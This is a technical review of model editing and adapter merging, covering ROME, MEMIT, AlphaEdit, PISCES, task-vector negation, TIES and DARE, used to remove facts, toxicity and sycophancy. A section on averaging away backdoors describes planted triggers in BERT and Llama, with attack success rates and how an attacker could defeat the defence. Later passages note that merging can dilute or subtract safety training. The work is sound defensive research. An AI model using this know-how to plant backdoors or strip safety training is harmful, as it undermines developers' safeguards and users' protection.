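A further test held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the effect of those layers must pass through later MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties when the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

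### ROME: one fact, one matrix

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes the second weight matrix W of one such MLP, which maps the MLP's neuron activations to the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the activations at the subject's last token as a key k that identifies the subject, and the output v = Wk as a value that holds the subject's properties. If the columns of K are the keys for many subjects and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V. In this view, W works as a lookup table, and an edit changes one entry.

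The new entry needs a key k\* and a value v\*. For the key, the researchers place 50 short random texts before the subject's name and average the activations, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. For the value, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. No weight changes during this search. A single formula then gives the new matrix:

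Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the error to correct. Dividing by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* scales the change so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. The matrix C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly ordinary keys extend in each direction. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ moves the change towards directions that ordinary keys seldom use. Of all the changes that produce the new value, this one disturbs the stored values least, measured by squared error.

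In the two-by-two example, W had rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the edit had to lower the second output for k = (1, 1) by 4. The basic edit changed row 2 by (−2, −2), which is what ROME would do if C were the identity matrix. Suppose instead that ordinary inputs lie mostly along the first coordinate, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1) and row 2 changes by (−0.4, −3.6). The second output for k still falls by 4, but for the common input (1, 0) it falls by only 0.4, compared with 2 under the basic edit. However, the second output for (1, −1), which the basic edit left unchanged, rises by 3.2. The covariance term moves the side effects to less typical inputs.

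Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. They counted an edit as effective if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They also tested rephrased prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the true answer should stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits were effective for 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones, while correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as effective on the original prompts but reduced correct answers about neighbouring subjects to 40.4%.

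Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which broadly matches the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines how well tracing predicts an edit's success.

In one example, the researchers edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine. They warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. So an edit made to hide a fact also makes the model give false information.

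### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts together. It collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the errors to correct in a matrix R, and computes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ protects existing knowledge more and gives less weight to the new facts. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, so it can leave a small error on each new fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this use of an exact constraint or a least-squares fit as the main difference between their objectives.

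MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the internal state that layer 8 should produce for each fact. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing one layer alters the inputs to later layers, so MEMIT recomputes them before changing the next.

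With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT kept most of the accuracy of single edits, while ROME, applied one fact at a time, began to deteriorate at 32 edits. Editing loses its speed advantage at this scale, at least in the original implementation, where MEMIT took 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3 hours, compared with about 29 minutes for fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned model could no longer write coherent text.

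### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

MEMIT balances old knowledge against new. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents weight changes along the directions that matter to a sample of existing knowledge. The researchers compute the keys K₀ for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions that these keys hardly use, which they call the null space of K₀. A projection matrix P removes every other direction from the weight change Δ. The projected change ΔP then satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the protected keys keep their values.

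If (1, 0) is the only protected key in the two-by-two example, the change to row 2 must be (0, −4). The output for (1, 0) doesn't change, but the output for (1, −1) rises by 4, which is more than under ROME. If the protected keys used every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Real keys seldom leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled facts.

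AlphaEdit is designed for sequential editing, in which new facts arrive over time, so it adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. The table gives CounterFact results, as percentages, from the three studies that introduced these methods.

| Model and edits | Method | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
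| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each test compares two answers, so ROME's scores of about 50% after 10,000 edits are what guessing would produce. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama 3, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, but a neighbouring subject's key may overlap with both the edited subject's key and the unprotected directions.

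### Edits without a replacement answer

All three methods need a subject that supplies the key and an object that determines the value. Some targets other than facts can be put in this form. In the moral judgement "stealing is wrong", for example, the action serves as the subject and the verdict as the object. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to such judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action.

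When a model tends to give bad advice on every subject, each prompt produces a different key and needs a different good answer, so correcting one reply does little to correct the next.

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) was an early attempt to edit a broader behaviour. Its method, DINM, locates a "toxic region" of the model and edits it using a single example, with a constraint that protects general knowledge. The researchers compared DINM with constrained fine-tuning, a subtraction method called Ext-Sub, and MEND, which uses a separate network to predict weight changes. They also tested DINM without the location step, without the constraint and without an added system prompt. They report that DINM detoxified the model better than the baselines did, improved safety in unsafe categories other than the example's, and caused a relatively minor loss of general ability.

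One example can't contain a replacement for every harmful answer. If an edit based on one example works across categories, it most likely strengthens a general response such as refusal. The knowledge behind the harmful answers could easily remain in the model afterwards.

### PISCES: erasing a concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that removes whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or guns, without writing replacement answers. It edits the fixed vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron's vector often mixes several unrelated concepts, so deleting the neuron would damage all of them.

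PISCES separates the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many features, each with its own direction and strength. To find the features for a concept, the researchers calculate which words each feature makes more or less likely. They keep a feature if the words it affects most are mostly about the concept, then check the selection by hand.

PISCES next finds the neurons whose vectors contain one of these features at a strength above a chosen fraction of the feature's maximum across all neurons. In those vectors, it replaces the feature's strength with −μ times that maximum, where μ sets the strength of the edit. It then converts the features back into an ordinary vector and overwrites the old one. If a feature has a strength of 5 in one neuron and a maximum of 6, μ = 2 changes the 5 to −12. The edited neuron then pushes the model away from the concept. PISCES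 leaves neurons below the threshold unchanged because every conversion introduces small errors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models 50 open questions about each concept and others about related subjects, such as The Lord of the Rings for Harry Potter. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two training methods, RMU and ELM. RMU fine-tunes the model to change its internal states, and ELM trains a LoRA adapter. They tried 100 settings of each method for every concept and model. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

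| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: related subjects | Gemma: concept after retraining | Llama: concept | Llama: related subjects | Llama: concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
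| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

Before retraining, PISCES is only slightly ahead of the best alternative in each model, and the differences in concept accuracy are well within the margins of error. Its advantage over MEMIT and AlphaEdit is clearer, especially in preserving knowledge of related subjects. Both methods can write many facts at once, but each fact has to be specified separately. To remove the concept of uranium, an engineer would have to list every relation involving uranium that the model stores.

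Concepts with closely matching features, such as golf and baseball, were easier to erase (the correlation between closeness of match and remaining accuracy was −0.72). Uranium had no closely matching features, and its results were worse. Erasing concepts that required more features also tended to reduce general knowledge more, although eleven concepts are too few to establish either pattern.

PISCES also needs an autoencoder for every MLP layer, and these take a lot of compute to train if nobody has published them. It identifies a concept by its vocabulary, but a disposition such as agreeing too readily with the user has no distinctive vocabulary, unlike Harry Potter, so it is unclear how an engineer would find its features.

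### Replacing an answer does not delete it

The retraining results in the table indicate whether the erased knowledge was still in the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing every passage that answered a test question. If the model could then answer those questions again, the knowledge had probably survived the edit.

In Llama, MEMIT reduced accuracy on the concept to 24.5% of its original level, and retraining restored all of it. Retraining also restored all of the accuracy lost with AlphaEdit and ELM, and almost all of that lost with RMU. After PISCES, retraining raised accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4%. Editing the directions that represent a concept thus made the knowledge harder to recover than replacing individual answers did, but PISCES still suppressed much of the knowledge rather than removing it.

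On Gemma, MEMIT and PISCES had similar results after retraining, at 52.1% and 51.5%. But MEMIT had reduced Gemma's score on the MMLU exam to 56.9% of its original level, compared with 97.2% for PISCES. A model this badly damaged may fail to recover an answer because it has become worse at answering questions in general.

Anyone who can work out the rank-one change made by a ROME edit can also undo the edit by subtracting that change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one pattern can reveal which layer was edited, and how the edited matrix can reveal which relation was edited. A developer who publishes the weights of an edited model could therefore draw attention to the information the edit was meant to hide.

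### Edits often miss implied facts

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answers should also place the tower in France and give the euro as the local currency. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. In its tests, prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, mostly those within two steps of the edited fact.

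An edit can fail to carry over even to a simple reversal of the same statement. Meng and colleagues note that ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation, because the key comes from the subject and the reversed sentence has a different subject.

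When a developer wants to remove information, each implication that an edit misses could leak it. A model may no longer name a person's employer but still give the employer's address when someone asks where that person works. The rephrased prompts in CounterFact would not detect this, because they test the same fact in different words.

One response is to teach the model the consequences of a new fact as well. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts in stories and trains models to reason from them in several steps. When Qwen3 learned the edits in five successive batches, it forgot some of the earlier ones, but the loss was modest. Scores on MMLU did not fall. However, this approach requires training, so it loses ROME's main advantage, which is that an engineer can calculate the change directly from one fact.

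### Repeated edits damage the model

In sequential editing, each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when ROME or MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened and it forgot earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, and a single ROME edit was also more likely to destabilise the whole model.

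AlphaEdit raised the number of edits a model can take before its general performance deteriorates. Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while older methods had brought the scores close to zero by about 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the main editing scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Results were also less consistent in newer model families.

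Several studies trace the damage to growth in the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of the overall size of their weights. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that this norm grows disproportionately, so the edited layers contribute too much to the model's output. Their method, ENCORE, limits this growth and stops the search for each new value early. They report 10,000 sequential edits without loss of performance on other tasks.

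In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which larger weights lead to larger value vectors in the next edit, and writing those vectors into the model makes the weights larger still. Rescaling each new value vector to a size typical of the original model extended the usable number of edits more than fourfold.

Other explanations concern the direction of the changes. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the loss of general ability to changes in the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly. Protecting these directions preserved substantially more ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead emphasises directions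 in which the model's internal states normally vary very little, because even a small edit is large by comparison there. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns weights and the other internal states. In that case, protecting only the dominant directions of the weights may leave part of the problem unsolved.

Whether edits are made in sequence or in one batch also matters. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits to the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B. This is earlier than in the other AlphaEdit studies, perhaps partly because of the choice of model. When the researchers wrote all the facts in one batch, editing still worked at 10,000 facts, so the number of facts alone cannot explain the failure.

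Liu and colleagues derive a sequential update that, at every step, gives the same matrix as editing all the facts so far in one batch. The update keeps a running sum of kkᵀ over the protected and edited keys, and uses it to correct the whole matrix whenever a new fact arrives. They also compare upper bounds on the size of the weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods such as AlphaEdit that take them into account, and stays constant for the new update. These are worst-case limits, and rounding errors can still make the sequential result drift from the batch result.

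A developer with a fixed list of facts to remove can avoid much of the problem of sequential editing by editing them all together. The problem remains when requests keep arriving, for example from people who want their personal data removed.

Claims that thousands of edits are safe also depend on what researchers measure afterwards. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models can still use the new facts when they follow instructions. Its own method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Using XSTest, a test of when models refuse requests, Suresh and Hariharan found that large numbers of AlphaEdit edits degraded refusal behaviour. Edits meant only to correct facts can therefore weaken a model's safety training, and a test of factual accuracy would not reveal this.

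## Adapter merging: adding and subtracting trained changes

In adapter merging, a developer fine-tunes a model or an adapter on examples of some behaviour, then subtracts the resulting weight change from a model, adds it to one, or averages it with other changes. Training determines which weights change, whereas in pruning and model editing an engineer has to choose them. Merging suits behaviours such as toxic style, which are easy to illustrate with examples but have no single subject or replacement answer to specify in an edit.

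### Task-vector negation

Ilharco and colleagues call this kind of calculation task arithmetic. To remove a behaviour, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of it and subtracts the resulting task vector τ, scaled by λ:

θ′ = θ − λτ

At λ = 1, the new model is as far from the original as the fine-tuned copy is, but in the opposite direction.

If fine-tuning caused a fault, a developer who still has the original model can go back to it. Subtraction is useful in harder cases, where the behaviour comes from pretraining or where the fine-tuning also taught the model something worth keeping. In these cases, it relies on the assumption that a change which strengthens a behaviour when added will weaken it when subtracted.

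A larger λ removes more of the behaviour but also does more damage. For small λ, the behaviour declines roughly in proportion to λ, while the damage to performance on ordinary text grows roughly with λ². The damage grows this way because pretraining has brought the loss on such text close to a minimum, where a small step in any direction increases the loss only slightly. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 would then double the reduction in the behaviour and quadruple the damage. These approximations fail for large changes, so developers choose λ by trial and error.

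In their 2022 experiment on GPT-2 Large, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic comments, and the copy produced toxic text in 57% of samples. Subtracting the copy's task vector from the original model cut the original's rate to 0.8% and raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.9. They also tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, using a separate task vector for each of eight tasks. In the largest version, subtraction lowered accuracy on the targeted task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, and accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, from 75.5% to 72.9%. As a control, a random change of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left accuracy on the targeted tasks at 60.9%. Subtraction therefore caused no more general loss than a random change of that size, while the forgetting depended on the direction of the change.

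Researchers usually choose λ by limiting how much the model's other performance can decline. For GPT-2, they used the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), which restricts fine-tuning to selected weights, requires the model to keep 95% of its performance on a control task. Reported reductions in unwanted behaviour depend on these limits. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that strong negation often harms fluency and that cautious merging can leave too much of the unsafe behaviour in place.

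### Arithmetic on LoRA factors

A LoRA adapter changes the weights by the product BA, but its file holds B and A separately. Arithmetic on the two factors can give a different result from arithmetic on the change itself.

Suppose that, for a single weight, one adapter has B = 2 and A = 1, and another has B = 1 and A = 4. Their changes are 2 and 4, which average 3. Averaging the factors first gives B = 1.5 and A = 2.5, and their product is 3.75. For any mixing proportion λ, combining the factors gives

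λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses this expansion to explain why developers should merge the products. The cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ pair one adapter's output directions with the other's input directions, a pairing neither adapter learned. In the example, the adapters' own changes shrink to 0.5 and 1, and the cross terms contribute the other 2.25.

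If both adapters have the same A, the problem disappears, because (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)A is exactly the weighted average of the two changes. Adapters that begin training from the same A may stay close to this case. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added adapters factor by factor and found that merging worked slightly better when the adapters had the same starting values. Averaging the products is always correct, but the average of two rank-r changes can have rank 2r, so it may need a larger adapter file.

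Negation has a similar pitfall. Reversing the sign of both factors changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so Zhang and colleagues reverse only B. When they reversed both factors of a toxic adapter as a check, the model still produced toxic text in 34.3% of samples, the same as before. They also used (IA)³ adapters, which multiply activations by trained numbers. A multiplier of 1 leaves an activation unchanged, so the opposite of 1.2 is 0.8. Reversing the sign to −1.2 would be a much larger change, and doing this throughout the model raised perplexity to 843.8.

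Rounding can also alter an adapter's effect. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which a weight of 0.5 can increase only in steps of about 0.004. Adding 0.001 therefore leaves the weight at 0.5. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares adapters that run alongside a model with the same adapters merged into its bf16 weights. To pass, both versions had to give the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 prompts, and their main results could differ by at most two percentage points. Only 3 of 51 trained models passed. Most differences were small, but merging weakened the effect of one training method whose changes were small and spread over many weights. A developer who has tested an adapter separately therefore needs to test the merged model too.

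### Subtracting an adapter trained to misbehave

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 Large toxicity experiment with adapters. They trained each type of adapter on 32,464 toxic comments, then subtracted it from the original model, using the same perplexity limit to choose λ.

| Weight change | Toxic samples after adding all of it | λ for subtraction | Toxic samples after subtraction | Perplexity after subtraction |
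|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | – | 5.8% | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.9 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 16.7 |
| (IA)³ | 20.5% | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.9 |

Adding the full fine-tuning change made the model more toxic than adding either kind of adapter did, but subtracting either adapter removed more toxicity. How strongly a change produces a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well subtracting it removes that behaviour. The researchers suggest that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change fewer parameters, which would allow a larger λ. The adapters' advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table, since Ilharco and colleagues had reached 0.8% with full fine-tuning.

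A second experiment used Alpaca-LoRA, an early chat model that consists of LLaMA and an adapter trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues continued training this adapter on 26,792 pairs of instructions and toxic replies, then subtracted only the difference between the new adapter and the old one. Subtracting a toxic adapter trained from scratch could have removed some of the model's ability to follow instructions too. With λ = 0.4, the share of toxic replies to 100 provocative instructions fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, neither version gave toxic replies, and GPT-4's average rating of helpfulness fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. The researchers also compared the replies to ordinary instructions themselves, and preferred the edited model's replies in 27% of cases and the original's in 31%. The loss of helpfulness was small, but the figures are rough because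 there were only 100 instructions of each kind.

A task vector can contain more than the unwanted behaviour, even when the starting point is carefully chosen. Training on toxic comments, for example, also teaches a model to write comments. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) try to separate the toxicity from the ability to write comments. They compare the toxic task vector with seven others from models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and general instructions. For each weight matrix, they look for output directions that several task vectors share. They measure the overlap as a squared cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and count a direction as shared if the value exceeds 0.85. They then remove the shared part from the toxic vector and subtract only the remainder from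 the model.

On Llama-2-7B, subtracting the ordinary toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen. Average accuracy on four general tests fell from 35.9% to 31.5%. Removing the shared part first lowered the toxicity scores further, to 5.9 and 32.1, and reduced accuracy less, to 34.2% or 34.7% depending on the toxic vector. Comparing with more task vectors preserved general ability better.

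Damirchi and colleagues took most of the competing results from an earlier study, so small differences between methods mean little. Model Surgery, one of the competing methods, changes rows of weights selected by examining the model's internal states. It scored 5.2 and 39.9 on toxicity with 34.9% accuracy, so the decomposition was clearly better only on ToxiGen. The decomposition also depends on the other task vectors. If several of them came from toxic models, the calculation would classify toxicity as shared and protect it from removal.

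### Adding a change that opposes the behaviour

A developer can also train a replacement for the unwanted behaviour and add the resulting change to the model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) applies this approach to models that become less safe when developers specialise them. Its method, MergeAlign, combines a domain vector, which holds what the model learned about its subject, with an alignment vector from safety training. On versions of Llama 3 specialised in medicine and finance, the paper reports substantial improvements in safety with little or no loss on tests of the subject. Developers can reuse the same alignment vector for several specialised models that share a base model.

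This approach has the opposite problem to negation, because it may add behaviour the developer does not want. The alignment vector also includes everything else that safety training taught, such as a tone or a habit of refusing borderline requests.

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, combine addition and subtraction in a method called contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract one weight change from the other. Suppose the two changes are c + d and c − d, where c is what both copies learned about the format and subject of the examples and d is the part specific to the behaviour. Subtracting cancels c and leaves 2d. Adding or subtracting a multiple of d then strengthens or weakens the behaviour. Fierro and Roger applied the method to sycophancy, among other behaviours,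 and found that it often generalised to new kinds of prompt better than activation steering. In practice c will not cancel exactly, but a developer can make it cancel more closely by using the same questions for both copies and varying only the answers. Damirchi and colleagues, by contrast, have to estimate the common part from whatever other models are available.

### Averaging away a backdoor

Subtraction and addition both require examples of the behaviour or its opposite. A developer who suspects a backdoor may have neither, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, propose averaging the suspect model with others that perform the same task. If n models have the same original weights W₀ and task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, the average is

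W′ = W₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n

Averaging n models reduces a backdoor present in only one of them to 1/n of its strength. The ability to do the task, which they all share, should survive.

The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in BERT, a small language model used here to classify text. The triggers included rare words, an inserted sentence and an unusual sentence structure. The researchers then averaged all five backdoored models with one clean model. The table gives the average percentage of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's chosen label. The clean model's figure is above zero because it also misclassifies some of the altered texts.

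| Classification task | Backdoored model | Average of six models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

Accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most about one percentage point. Averaging adapters for two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, gave similar results.

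The number of models mattered more than whether they were clean. On film reviews, averaging a backdoored model with one clean model left attack success at 35–66%, depending on the trigger. Averaging the five backdoored models without any clean one reduced it to 4–49%, because each model lacked the other four triggers. An attacker could defeat this defence by supplying several of the models and planting the same backdoor in each, since averaging would then preserve the backdoor along with the ability to do the task.

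Dilution also depends on how strong each change is. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes through its data and the clean one for only three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after merging. Averaging with a single clean model trained on other film reviews left the rare-word attack's success rate at 99.5%, but also adding models trained on restaurant and product reviews reduced it to 13.1%.

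In a test on text generation, a backdoored model produced a malicious phrase in 98.5% of triggered cases, and averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2.0%. But the averaged model scored lower than the clean model on all four general benchmarks. A developer whose clean model does everything required would do better to use it alone. Averaging is worthwhile when the suspect model has an ability that the clean one lacks, but it will weaken that ability too.

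### Interference, TIES and DARE

When a developer combines several adapters, one adapter's change can cancel or distort another's. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Simple merging lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 10.5 percentage points and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 18.3 points. Halving the changes kept the results within a standard error of the original model's. Public collections also contained faulty adapters, some made for a different version of the base model and others with almost no weight change. Including them inflated the measured interference by about 10 points.

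TIES, which stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to reduce interference at each weight. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found in *TIES-Merging* that models fine-tuned on eleven tasks performed about as well when they kept only the largest 20% of each task vector's values. TIES therefore sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

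Suppose three task vectors change one weight by +0.9, −0.5 and +0.02. A plain average gives +0.14, which is much smaller than the first vector's change. TIES first drops the +0.02 as too small. The other two changes add up to +0.4, which is positive, so TIES averages only the positive changes that remain. Only +0.9 qualifies, so the merged change is +0.9 before any overall scaling.

On T5-Large, merging with TIES gave an average score of 76.9%, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic. Separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8%, so TIES recovered only part of what merging had lost. On the smaller T5-Base, when the researchers had no data for choosing the settings, task arithmetic scored 73.2% and TIES scored 69.7%.

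DARE ("drop and rescale") instead removes changes at random. It drops a fraction p of them and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the average change stays the same. At p = 0.9, one change in ten is kept and becomes ten times larger, and two adapters both change the same weight only about 1% of the time. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) reports that models keep nearly the same internal states after losing 90% of their changes, with cosine similarities above 0.95, and that leaving out the rescaling usually makes results worse. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. It argues that the products of the changes and the loss gradients need only be random, so that their effects on the loss tend to cancel.

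Both methods are designed to preserve what each adapter does, which limits their use for removing behaviour. With a single task vector there are no signs to reconcile, so TIES only trims, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes. With several task vectors, TIES can work against a removal. If the −0.5 in the example came from subtracting a toxic adapter and the +0.9 from adding a useful skill, TIES would discard the removal at that weight. In the backdoor experiments on film reviews, TIES reduced attack success to 22.8%, almost the same as plain averaging (23.1%).

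### Merging can bring in unsafe behaviour

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging techniques and found that they passed on misalignment as well as expertise. They propose generating examples of safe behaviour and of the relevant subject, and using both to calculate the merge. The resulting models did well on both safety and subject expertise. A developer who chooses the scaling factors by testing only the new skill has no comparable protection against passing on misalignment.

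A merge can weaken safety even when none of the models learned anything harmful. Safety training is a weight change, so averaging with a model that lacks it dilutes it, just as averaging can dilute a backdoor. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in different proportions. As the share of the base model grew, safety scores on ToxiGen fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which is consistent with merging affecting how the models behaved more than what they knew. The researchers argue that a merged model will be at least as safe as its base model, which is already public. That standard is too low for a company whose customers expect the behaviour of the safety-trained version. Somebody who wants an unsafe model can also subtract the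 safety training, according to the survey of model merging.

Such losses can be hard to see. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes cases where a toxicity classifier rated replies from models merged by simple methods as acceptable, although measurements showed that the models' internal states had moved away from those of the safety-trained model. The paper uses these measurements to support its own merging method, so they are not an independent check.

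*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) uses a distance measure called E-DIEM to identify the layers of a single adapter that weaken safety, and deletes them. Deleting an adapter layer sets BA to zero there, so that layer of the model returns to its original weights while the rest of the adapter still applies. The researchers also tried replacing the layers with adjusted versions. Because each deleted layer may also have helped with the adapter's intended task, they compared safety and usefulness for different numbers of deletions.

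### Whether behaviour is additive in weight space

All these calculations treat behaviours as additive, meaning that adding a weight change should add the behaviour, subtracting it should remove the behaviour, and other changes should not alter either effect. Weights can always be added and subtracted, but a model's output is not a linear function of its weights, so researchers have to test whether behaviours are additive.

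Some of the evidence favours merging. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly perpendicular, except for similar tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. Adding the vectors for all eight tasks to one model preserved 91.2% of the separate models' performance on average. This may have worked so well because nearly perpendicular changes overlap little, which leaves little for a merge to distort.

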